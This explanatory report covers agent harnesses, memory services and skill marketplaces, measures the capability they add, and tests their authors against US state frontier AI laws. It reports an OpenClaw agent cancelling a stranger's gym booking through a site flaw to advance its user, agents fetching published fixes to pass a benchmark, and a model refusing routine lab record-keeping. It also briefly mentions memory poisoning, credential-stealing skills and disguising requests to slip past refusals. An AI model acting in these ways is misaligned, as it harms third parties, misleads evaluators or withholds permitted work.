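# Agent frameworks, memory services and skill marketplaces under frontier AI law

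## Who builds the software around frontier models, and how it works

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. The model takes in text and produces text. The program assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in its output, such as running a command or sending an email, and returns the results to the model until the task ends. A few companies train the most capable models, called frontier models. Many more companies, non-profits and individuals write the programs around those models, and most of them have never trained a model.

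A scaffold is any software around a model that changes what the model can do without changing its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to a given text. The central piece is usually the harness, or agent framework, which runs the model in a loop. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, defines it as the software that "manages context, tool use, prompts, state, and control flow". Other scaffolds plug into a harness. A memory service stores what an agent has seen or learned and returns selected parts in later sessions. A skill is a packaged set of instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task. A skill marketplace is a public registry from which people or agents install skills that others wrote.

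California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that place duties on people who train models. A scaffold author, meaning a person or company that makes or distributes the software around a model, can improve the model's performance without training anything.

### What happens when an agent runs

OpenClaw is a convenient example because its code and documentation are public. It is an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram or Discord. According to Mondaq (2026), it has direct access to local files and system commands, and its users can choose among various language models. Each message starts a run, which OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence (saving what happened).

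1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see. OpenClaw combines its own base prompt, a prompt about the installed skills and some context files from the user's workspace with the conversation so far. The model has no other access to the user's history or to the available tools, which is why freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* ranks context assembly as the most consequential engineering decision in an agent.
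2. The harness sends this text to the model, often over the internet to the company that hosts it. The model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call: a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters, for instance to open the file with the form in it.
3. The harness checks the request against the tool's expected format and runs the tool. Plugins can step in here and block the call.
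4. The result goes into the conversation, and the harness calls the model again with the longer text. This repeats until the model gives a final reply or the run fails.

Every action that reaches the user's computer or the outside world passes through code that the harness author wrote or that somebody else plugged in, so the model never opens a file itself.

Capability can grow while the weights stay the same, because it also depends on the context the model receives and on what happens to its output. Ignoring randomness, the output can be written as *y = f(w, c)*, where *w* stands for the weights and *c* for the context. Training sets *w*. The scaffold author decides how to build *c* at every step and what happens to *y* afterwards. If *c* lacks a fact that the task needs, the model may fail, and a scaffold that supplies the fact can turn the failure into a success. If *y* is a correct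 command, it has no effect until a program runs it. Evaluators call the gain in measured performance from a scaffold "capability uplift", and its size varies a great deal with the task and the model.

Willison (2026), who keeps a weblog on AI tools, described a case in August 2026 in which an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found that an Australian gym's booking website did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tried cancelling the place of the person at the top of the waitlist. It succeeded, and reported that its user had moved from fourth place to third. Without a harness, the same model could have written the request, but it could not have sent it or learned that it worked.

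### How a memory service works

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) compares a "stateless" model to a borrowed phone, which has powerful hardware but can't help much without your contacts, messages and log-ins. Within a session, the harness gets around this by resending the whole conversation with each call. Across sessions, or once the conversation outgrows the context window, the information has to be stored elsewhere.

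A memory service first takes the transcript, during or after a session, and usually has a model condense it into short entries, such as "the user's expense forms go to the Leeds office". In a common design, it stores each entry with an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, may save memory before it compresses the middle of a long conversation because compression loses detail, according to Nous Research's *Agent loop*.

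Next month the user asks for help with another form. The service computes an embedding for the new message, ranks the stored entries by how close their embeddings lie to it, and picks the top few. It can't return everything, since the context has limited room and irrelevant text can distract the model. The harness then pastes the chosen entries into the context, and the model reads "Leeds office" as it would read any other text. Deleting the entry undoes the lesson completely, which is a good sign that the weights never held it. (By the same route, an attacker who can plant an entry can influence sessions weeks later.)

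An agent's memory doesn't have to come from a separate company. OpenClaw keeps it in ordinary text files on the user's machine. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* counts seven such files for the system prompts, including one for long-term memory, plus a folder of daily memories, all of which the system updates on its own. The August 2026 release, which the project calls OpenClaw 2.0, added more ways to manage memory. According to the Japanese trade publication @IT's *OpenClawが事実上の「2.0」にアップデート、1.6万PRでAIエージェントを「使う」から「育てる」へ*, the agent can retrieve context from past conversations with the same user, and a background process uses a model to sort memories and promote some of them, with a note of their source, into long-term storage. Such an agent can get better at its user's work over several weeks without a new model or harness release.

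### How an agent finds and loads a skill

Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description, followed by instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. The format addresses the limited space in a model's context window, because an agent with two hundred skills can't read them all before every task.

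Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) uses a PDF skill to show how loading works. Claude, Anthropic's model, already understood PDFs well but had limited ability to edit them. When a session starts, the harness puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt. If the model judges that the PDF skill is relevant to the user's request, it calls a tool to read that skill's SKILL.md. That file refers to a second one, forms.md, which has instructions for filling in forms, and the model opens it if the task needs them. The skill also includes a Python script that lists every field in a form. The agent can run the script without loading it or the PDF into the context, so only the output takes up room there. The Agent Skills standard's website calls the three stages discovery, activation and execution.

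The instructions changed what the model read, and the script did work that the model would have done badly or slowly by generating text. The script's author may know nothing about machine learning, and may not be a person. According to @IT, OpenClaw 2.0 can collect reusable lessons from an agent's work and apply approved skills automatically, but it changes skills the user wrote only if the user agrees or has configured it to do so.

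### Who publishes, who hosts and who gets paid

LangChain began as an open-source package that Harrison Chase put online in October 2022, with "no company at the time" (Chase, 2025, *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*). The company followed in early 2023. *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that it released LangGraph, an open-source framework for agents whose work can loop back or branch, in January 2024, and a managed service that runs the infrastructure for customers in August 2026. LangSmith, its commercial platform, deploys and monitors agents. Investors valued the company at $3 billion in November 2026. LangChain's role depends on the product. A developer who downloads LangGraph can run it on machines that LangChain doesn't operate, whereas a customer of the managed service relies on LangChain to keep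 the agent running. CrewAI is another open-source framework with a company of the same name behind it.

Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberger* that OpenClaw's creator joined OpenAI in February 2026, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the project would be housed in a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. The foundation, now an American non-profit, pays a small staff and publishes the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it. OpenClaw lists the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as another major one. Most contributors are outsiders. OpenClaw counted 933 contributors to the August release, 569 of them contributing for the first time. Microsoft's Scout agents use OpenClaw's technology, and Nvidia offers a one-command installation that bundles OpenClaw with Nvidia's own open models.

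The foundation stresses its independence, and the licence protects users if OpenAI loses interest. But Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while leading a team inside OpenAI. A scaffold author can be legally separate from a frontier developer but fairly close to one in practice. Frontier developers also write scaffolds themselves. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a software kit for embedding the loop from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in other people's applications.

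The companies Letta, Mem0 and Zep offer memory for other people's agents. It matters where a memory product stores its entries. A provider that hosts them holds a growing record of its customers' conversations and work, while a provider whose customers run the software themselves may hold nothing. Moure and colleagues describe a third arrangement, in which the user chooses a hub that many applications read from and write to. In August 2025 they found memory servers already in use but no standard for what such a server should expose or how it should handle consent.

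Skills have by far the most authors. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reported totals of 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations as of October, with more than 70 agent platforms supporting the format. These are Anthropic's own counts, and they don't show how many of the million skills anybody uses. Anthropic has since transferred control of the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation.

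ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, stores and distributes skills. Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can publish, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. Each upload creates a version that nobody can alter, with its files, source and scan results on a public page (OpenClaw, *How ClawHub Works*). Automated checks can hold or block a release, users can report one, and moderators can hide it or ban the account. Installing a skill copies it to the user's machine, where the user's own agent, not ClawHub, runs it. The service is free and every skill is public, so publishers aren't selling anything there. Some have uploaded skills that steal credentials. Vercel, a web-hosting company, made another directory, *The Agent Skills Directory*, from which one command installs a skill for many agents.

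### Five example parties

The five parties below are invented to make the legal tests easier to follow, but each resembles real actors. All five have users in the United States and the European Union.

| Party | What it makes | What it runs for others | Income from it | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer | An open-source harness, with other volunteers | Nothing | None | None |
| The memory company | A memory service for agents | Storage and retrieval of customers' entries | Subscriptions | None |
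| The skill publisher | One skill with a script | Nothing | None | None |
| The marketplace operator | A public registry of skills | Hosting, scanning and removal of skills | Sponsorship | None |
| The harness company | A coding agent | The agent itself, on its own servers | Subscriptions | Post-trains an open-weight model |

The maintainer reviews other people's changes and decides which go into the harness. Users run it at home with whatever model they like, and the maintainer sees none of their data. The memory company rents a model from a large developer to write its summaries. The skill publisher has one skill, which teaches an agent to check a network for known security holes. That is useful to both the network's owner and an attacker. The marketplace operator didn't write the skill, but it hosts a copy and could take it down.

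Only the harness company changes any weights. It starts with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and trains it further on records of tasks that its coding agent completed. This post-training takes a small fraction of the computing that the original developer used. The company then offers the altered model in its product under its own name.

In the California, New York and Illinois laws, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or begun to. Four of the five parties train nothing, and the fifth does a little further training on a model that someone else trained at much larger scale. Yet any of them might supply the part that lets an agent do something dangerous that the model alone could not, and the skill publisher could do so in an afternoon. Do laws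 based on training operations apply to any of these parties, and if not, which rules do?

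## Measuring how much capability a scaffold adds

A law that ignores the developers of skills and memory services misses little if their products move a model's performance by only a point or two. But if one of these products improves performance as much as half a year of model development, a legal threshold based on training compute misses a good deal. Anyone with a set of tasks and some money for model calls can test which is closer to the truth.

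### The definition and the test

Write S(*m*, *h*) for the score of model *m* in scaffold *h* on a fixed set of tasks, usually the percentage it solves. The capability uplift of a new scaffold *h₁* over a baseline *h₀* is

*U* = S(*m*, *h₁*) − S(*m*, *h₀*)

The model, tasks, number of attempts and token budget are the same in both terms. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for.

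The skill publisher from the previous section, whose skill teaches an agent to check a network for known holes, could build sixty small networks and plant one hole in each. It could then run the same model in the same harness on every network, three times with the skill installed and three times without, and use a script to check whether the agent found the hole. If the agent finds 30% of the holes without the skill and 45% with it, *U* is 15 percentage points.

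The measured gain from a scaffold needs an interval, because an agent's results vary between runs. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 19% of coding tasks flipped between pass and fail across two identical runs of a small model. A gap between two scaffolds means little until the evaluator has compared it with the gap between two runs of the same scaffold. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that earlier harness comparisons lacked this control. They estimate that a 45-task test detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while a 445-task test detects a 5-point difference 80% of the time.

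The harness company has a further problem, since it changed the weights as well. Call its post-trained model *m′*. Its total gain over the original model in an ordinary harness splits into two parts:

S(*m′*, *h₁*) − S(*m*, *h₀*) = [S(*m′*, *h₁*) − S(*m*, *h₁*)] + [S(*m*, *h₁*) − S(*m*, *h₀*)]

The first bracket is the effect of training and the second is the uplift. To separate them, the company has to run the original open-weight model in its own harness. Even then the split isn't unique, because a model can come to depend on the harness it was trained in. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when run in another.

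Percentage points on an unfamiliar test are hard to interpret. One remedy is to ask how long model developers took to produce the same gain. If *m₁* and *m₂* are successive models released Δ*t* months apart, and both ran in the baseline scaffold, then

months of progress = Δ*t* × *U* / [S(*m₂*, *h₀*) − S(*m₁*, *h₀*)]

### Two results from the ARC benchmarks

Johan Land, an independent researcher, outscored every frontier developer on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark without training a model. Its visual puzzles require the solver to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that uses three commercial models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5) to generate up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle. The models read the puzzle as text or as an image, or write code to solve it. Three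 GPT-5.2 judges then read all the candidates' reasoning together and choose two answers, the number the benchmark allows. In February 2026 the foundation that runs the benchmark announced that the system had scored 72.9% on puzzles Land had never seen, compared with 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model on the leaderboard.

The 18.7-point gap isn't a clean value of *U*. The system mixes three models, so there is no single *m* to hold fixed, and it cost $38.99 a puzzle against $15.72 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Plain GPT-5.2 at its extra-high reasoning setting reached 52.9% for $1.90. Some of the gain comes from design. On the public puzzles, the judges solved seven more of the 167 test items than a majority vote over the same candidates would have. That is about four points, which suggests that much of the rest came from generating many varied answers.

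The second result shows the opposite pattern of costs. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing, and the score also depends on how few actions the agent uses compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 scores of OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps a text record of the game and the model's visible notes, and drops the oldest turns when the context fills up. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long histories instead of cutting them.

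| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, so the difference between them reflects a change in effort as well as a change in harness. At equal effort the uplift is still very large, and the better harness also cost less, at about $17,000 versus $26,000 at maximum effort.

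No third party can take credit for most of this, because the Adapter uses context features that OpenAI built and runs, and an outside harness author can only switch them on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that switching them on raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

Outsiders might still get a good part of the gain by themselves. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) breaks down the gap for a different model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four games. Replacing dropped turns with a summary written by the model, while keeping the Standard harness's prompt to take notes, recovered 86% of a 63-point gap without replaying any hidden reasoning. Any harness author could write that feature. But the estimate is uncertain because it rests on one run per game and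 setting, and two runs of one setting on one game scored 58 and 18.

A second experiment by Lencevicius gives much firmer evidence and explains why the harness mattered so much here. In short synthetic tasks, a low-cost OpenAI model saw a fact early and needed it later, after the harness had dropped it. The model succeeded 200 times out of 200 when it could look the fact up again, but only 15 times out of 200 when it couldn't, which is about what guessing would give. Games are full of facts that can't be looked up again, such as what happened when the player tried a certain move on an earlier level.

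### What skills add

Skills have the best-controlled evidence. For *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 87 tasks from eight fields, each with a set of human-written skills for that class of problem. They ran 18 pairings of model and harness on every task, three times with the skills and three times without, in identical containers, and graded the results with a script. The instructions never named the skills, so the agent had to find them. With skills, average success rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every pairing improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

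On three of the pairings, the agent also wrote its own skills first and then worked with only those. It scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes it never found the skills it had written, and sometimes their content was wrong but stated with confidence. *SoK* (2026) reports that in an earlier edition of the benchmark, self-written skills scored only 1.3 points below the baseline. The size of the penalty is uncertain because the task set has changed between editions, but self-written skills showed no benefit in either one.

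A skill downloaded from a marketplace probably adds less than 16.6 points. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit shrinks substantially when the agent has to search a large collection of general-purpose skills. The benefit also depends on the model and harness, so a skill's uplift can only be stated for a given combination of the two. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng and Xing, 2026) ran the same skills in nine configurations and found that on 37% of tasks the skills helped some configurations and hurt others.

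### One example in months

The SkillsBench data include two successive Anthropic models in the same open-source harness, OpenHands, which is what the conversion needs.

| OpenHands, 87 tasks | No skills | Curated skills | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |

(The uplift figures come from unrounded scores.)

Without skills, Opus 4.8 scored 45.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 42.1%, a gain of 3.6 points from one release. Skills added 11.1 points to Opus 4.7's score, equal to about 3.1 such releases (11.1 / 3.6). Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Opus 5 in late July, with 4.7 and 4.8 in between, or about 1.8 months per release. The skills were therefore worth about 5.6 months of progress (3.1 × 1.8). Opus 4.7 with skills also outscored Opus 4.8 without them, 53.1% to 45.7%.

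The 5.6 figure is uncertain. Each score averages 87 × 3 = 261 runs. If a task's outcome flips between identical runs 19% of the time, as in the coding test above, the variance of a single run is about 0.19 / 2 = 0.095, and the standard error of a difference between two scores is √(2 × 0.095 / 261), or about 2.7 points. A 95% interval therefore extends about 5.3 points either way. This puts the uplift between about 6 and 16 points, which is clearly positive, but the model step could be anywhere from −1.7 to 8.9. If the true step were 8.9, the skills would be worth a little over two months. If it were zero, the conversion would be undefined because it divides by the step. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since this rough calculation uses a flip rate from another test and leaves out variation from the choice of tasks.

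Even where noise isn't a problem, uneven progress between models makes it hard to express a scaffold's uplift as months of progress. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. Astra's 35.9-point uplift at maximum effort is almost five times the gain from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but two-thirds of the gain from Sol to Astra. A claim about months of progress should therefore name both reference models.

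### What memory adds

Memory helps when the agent can't easily recover what it has forgotten. *MemGym* (2026) compared agents with and without memory mechanisms in three settings. It found roughly no effect on coding, where the agent can reread the files, and a clear benefit on customer-service dialogues and web tasks, where the information it needs is in past turns. This fits Lencevicius's result with dropped facts.

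*One Run Is Not Enough* also supports the coding finding. It describes a paired test on 98 coding tasks with a small version of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model. Reminding the agent of its last finding made no measurable difference, as it solved 47 tasks with the reminder and 48 without. The interval excludes gains above about 6 percentage points and harms above about 8. The test covered only one simple reminder, not notes that the agent writes for itself.

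The results differ for tasks that span linked sessions. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from the MemoryArena benchmark in which agents with an active memory system completed over 80% of tasks that depended on earlier sessions, while agents with only a long context completed about 45%. The survey takes this as a sign that memory often matters more than the choice of model. That seems too strong given the coding results, but the linked-session test is the relevant one for the memory company's customers, whose agents return to the same work every week.

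Memory can also fail to transfer. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), the model GLM solved 98% of a stream of puzzles and stored its programs and notes. Qwen, the model under test, then received this store and did no better on new puzzles made from the same building blocks. Without extra training, Qwen solved 31 of 100 new puzzles in a plain loop with no memory and 18 in one elaborate harness, so the uplift was negative.

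### Swapping one finished harness for another

Harness vendors compete on benchmark scores, so the small differences between mature products are a little surprising. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) ran twelve models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. The lead author works at the OpenClaw Foundation, and OpenClaw came first, but it beat the next harness by only a hundredth of a point, so the conflict of interest hardly matters to the main finding.

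Liu and Han found a similar result for software repairs. Most of the differences they could bound were within 5 points, and swapping the harness changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same harness. The exceptions depended on which harness was paired with which model. OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led another harness by 14 points with a different model.

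*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports some evidence the other way. Across its grid of models and harnesses, changing the model moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points, and changing the harness reversed six of nine model comparisons. The experiment is much smaller than the other two, and it deliberately varied the harnesses along a few dimensions instead of testing products as they ship.

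These differences are much smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3 because the baselines differ. Two finished harnesses both let the model open files, run commands and keep track of a long session, while a model with no harness scores zero on any task that requires opening a file. The maintainer's open-source harness therefore adds a great deal over no harness and perhaps a point or two over its nearest free rival. The rival seems the fairer baseline for judging one author's contribution, since a user who lost that harness would install another.

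### How a measured uplift goes wrong

Unequal budgets are the most common problem, because a scaffold that makes five attempts will usually look better than a baseline that makes one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested a popular method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own harness after studying its failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the original harness averaged 68.2% and the rewritten one got 67.4%. Spending the same budget on five attempts with the original harness, and letting the model choose the best, gave 72.3%.

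Contamination is harder to see. Tuning a scaffold on the test tasks makes its score a measure of how well it fits those tasks. When Wang and colleagues rewrote harnesses on one part of Terminal-Bench and tested them on another, the average gain was zero. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that a handcrafted harness took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another. The 97.1% is real, but it mostly reflects what the harness's designers knew about that kind of game. Adapting to one task at a time can still be useful. When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.8 rewrite its harness separately for each public ARC-AGI-3 game, it averaged 77.5, compared with 43.3 when it retried with a fixed harness on the same budget.

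Agents also cheat, or at least solve tasks in ways the evaluator didn't intend. In early runs by Liu and Han, the agents had web access, and 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the bug from GitHub. A scaffold with a good search tool would have appeared to add a lot of capability on that test. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed network access.

Some comparisons change both the model and the harness. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake.

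Finally, a better model can gain less from the same scaffold. Land expects the gap between his system and its best single component to narrow as models improve, and says newer releases had already narrowed it. In the worked example, the same skills added 11.1 points for Opus 4.7 and 8.4 for Opus 4.8, though that difference is within the noise. But the weakest model in SkillsBench gained the least, 4.1 points, apparently because a model needs some competence to use a skill. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models in seven harnesses, found that stronger models were less sensitive to the harness under one scoring rule (a correlation of −0.73) but not under another (+0.16). Uplift figures are therefore best reported with the model's name and the date, and measured again when a new model comes out.

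### Uplift on dangerous tasks

These results are for general uplift on office work, coding, science and games. Lawmakers worry about uplift on narrower tasks, such as breaking into a network or making a pathogen. There is no reason to expect the two to be equal. A memory service might help a great deal with customer complaints but not at all with writing an exploit.

The nearest evidence in SkillsBench is its seven cybersecurity tasks, where skills raised the average from 29.5% to 48.4%, a gain of 18.9 points compared with 11.6 for ordinary software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most when the work needs specialised procedures that were rare in the model's training data, which is probably true of many dangerous tasks. But seven tasks is a very small sample, and the results varied widely. One task, on detecting intrusions, went from zero to 81.5%, while another fell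 by 7.4 points. Detecting intrusions is also defensive work, and skills might affect performance on attack tasks quite differently.

Refusals complicate the measurement further. Models decline some dangerous requests, so a low baseline may reflect refusals instead of inability, and a scaffold can raise the score just by making a request look harmless. Models also refuse some harmless work. In the replication by Lencevicius, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 refused steps of a routine record-keeping task on biological grounds, in a simulated laboratory sample-tracking system. An evaluator would have to count refusals separately from failures, both with and without the scaffold.

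Developers publish scores on offensive tasks for their own models. Willison relays OpenAI's figures for ExploitGym, a benchmark of security exploits, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% and Astra 42.4%. The 12.1-point gap could be the denominator in a months-of-progress calculation. The numerator would be the change in Sol's score on the same benchmark when a particular outside skill is added to a baseline harness. Public results of that kind for third-party scaffolds are scarce. Frontier developers have their own reasons, and some legal duties, to find out the most their models can do, but testing with a strong in-house scaffold doesn't show how much a skill newly uploaded to a marketplace by a third party adds.

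The skill publisher would need only 42 runs to test one skill with one model on seven tasks like those in SkillsBench's cybersecurity comparison, which took 7 × 18 × 2 × 3 = 756 runs across all 18 pairings. It would be harder to build realistic targets that an agent can be allowed to attack, and to decide what to do with the results, since a public table of attack skills ranked by uplift would also show attackers which ones to use.

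## Checking a scaffold author against US frontier AI laws

A scaffold's measured uplift does not affect whether a US frontier AI law covers its author. Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, coverage depends first on whether a person trained a model, and then on computing operations and revenue. A skill that doubled an agent's success at breaking into networks would not change its publisher's position under any of the three.

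California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties do not apply until 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York's definitions match California's nearly word for word, and Illinois modelled much of its Act on the other two. The same test therefore works for all three states unless the numbers are close to a threshold. Connecticut has a narrower law, which Tam's *United States* describes as focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

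### Four questions in order

1. Did the person train a foundation model, or begin to? A foundation model is one with a broad training data set, general output and a wide range of possible tasks.
2. Did the model's training take more than 10^26 operations? A chip that does 10^15 useful operations a second would need about 3,200 years to get there. Ten thousand such chips would need nearly four months.
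3. Did this person use that much computing, or did most of it come from whoever trained the base model?
4. Did the person and its affiliates together have gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the test ends. A person with three yes answers is a frontier developer, who must publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A person with four is a large frontier developer, who must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs, and Illinois requires a yearly outside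 audit.

New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

| Party | Trained a foundation model? | Over 10^26 operations? | Over $500 million? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer | No | | | Outside |
| The memory company | No | | | Outside |
| The skill publisher | No | | | Outside |
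| The marketplace operator | No | | | Outside |
| The harness company | Yes, by further training | Depends on the base model | No | Outside, or disputed |

The maintainer and the other volunteers fall outside these laws because none of them trained a model. Having no company doesn't exempt them, since New York's definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which describes an open-source project fairly well. The memory company rents the model that writes its summaries. Even if it trained its own embedding model, it would be hard to argue that software for turning text into lists of numbers is "designed for generality of output". The same would be true of a small classifier that the marketplace operator trained to spot malicious uploads.

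### Whose computing counts

The harness company does train, so its legal position depends on how much compute went into the base model. Suppose its post-training took 10^23 operations, which 64 of the chips above could do in under three weeks. If the base model took 6×10^25 operations, the total is 6.01×10^25 and no state law applies. If the base model took 3×10^26, the total is well over the threshold, even though the harness company contributed only about 0.03% of the operations.

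California and New York define a frontier model by the total computing used to train it, including the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. To be a frontier developer, a person must have trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet that definition.

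These two definitions can give different results when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a firm releases an open-weight model that took 6×10^25 operations to train, and a second company adds 5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The resulting model totals 1.1×10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. Whether the second company is a frontier developer depends on how to read "the person has used". A combined reading counts the base model's operations along with the person's own, while an own-compute reading counts only the operations that the person ran.

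| Base model | Further training by the company | Total | Combined reading | Own-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^25, another firm's | 5×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Frontier developer | Not one |
| 6×10^25, its own | 5×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| 3×10^26, another firm's | 10^23 | 3.001×10^26 | Frontier developer | Not one |
| 6×10^25, another firm's | 10^23 | 6.01×10^25 | Not one | Not one |
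| 6×10^25, another firm's | 1.2×10^26 | 1.8×10^26 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

The combined reading has decent support in the text. The definition of a developer incorporates the whole definition of a frontier model, including the rule for adding up computing power. That rule covers modifications to "a preceding foundation model" and doesn't require the developer to have made the earlier model. The combined reading also fits the purpose of the laws, since the danger comes from the finished model, however many companies trained it.

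The best evidence for the own-compute reading is the grammar. The person is the one who "has used" the computing, and the second company used 5×10^25. A weaker argument is that the combined reading makes the phrase redundant, because anyone who "has trained" a frontier model would already qualify without it. But the phrase also covers training runs still in progress, when the only computing to count is what the person intends to use. The rule that adds later training to the original run also has a purpose under the own-compute reading, because it stops a developer from escaping the law by splitting its own training into two stages, as in the table's second row.

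The small fine-tune seems to me to tip the balance against the combined reading, or at least it would trouble a judge. On that reading, a student who rents a few chips for a weekend to fine-tune an open model above 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer who must maintain a website and report incidents. It's hard to believe that either legislature meant that. But the own-compute reading also has an odd result. In the 1.1×10^26 case, there is a frontier model but no frontier developer, so nobody owes a transparency report for it. Nor is there a "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense, because the definition begins with a frontier developer's conduct.

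New York's law partly addresses this gap. If the two firms planned the base model and the reinforcement learning together, they might count as a "group of persons acting in concert", and so as a single person who used all 1.1×10^26 operations. California's definitions don't include "person".

Illinois may differ on the main question. Morrison Foerster describes a frontier developer there as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". That description lacks the separate words about what the person used. If the statute is worded the same way, the combined reading is stronger in Illinois than in the other two states.

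How much the dispute matters depends on revenue. Ten thousand chips would need about two months to perform 5×10^25 operations, so a company with that much hardware may well have more than $500 million in revenue. It could have all the duties of a large frontier developer under one reading and none under the other. The harness company, with perhaps $40 million in subscriptions, would at worst be an ordinary frontier developer. New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties for failures by *large* frontier developers, so a smaller one has duties there but doesn't face those penalties.

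New York's transparency report for an ordinary frontier developer takes little work. A model card is enough if it gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A harness company that builds on a base model whose training used close to 10^26 operations or more might as well publish one as a precaution. It should also ask the base model's developer how much computing the original run took, since it can't answer the second question without that number.

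### Whether memory or prompt work is a "material modification"

Suppose the memory company's rented model processes 50 billion tokens of customers' histories a month, at 10^12 operations per token. That is 5×10^22 operations a month, so reaching 10^26 would take 2,000 months. On the own-compute reading, then, the company would be far below the threshold whether or not this work counts as modifying a model.

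Whether adding a memory store counts as a material modification matters a lot on the combined reading, because the underlying model may already be above the threshold. If it did count, and making the modification counted as training, the memory company would become a frontier developer as soon as it connected its service to a model above the threshold. By the same reasoning, so would a user who wrote a long enough prompt.

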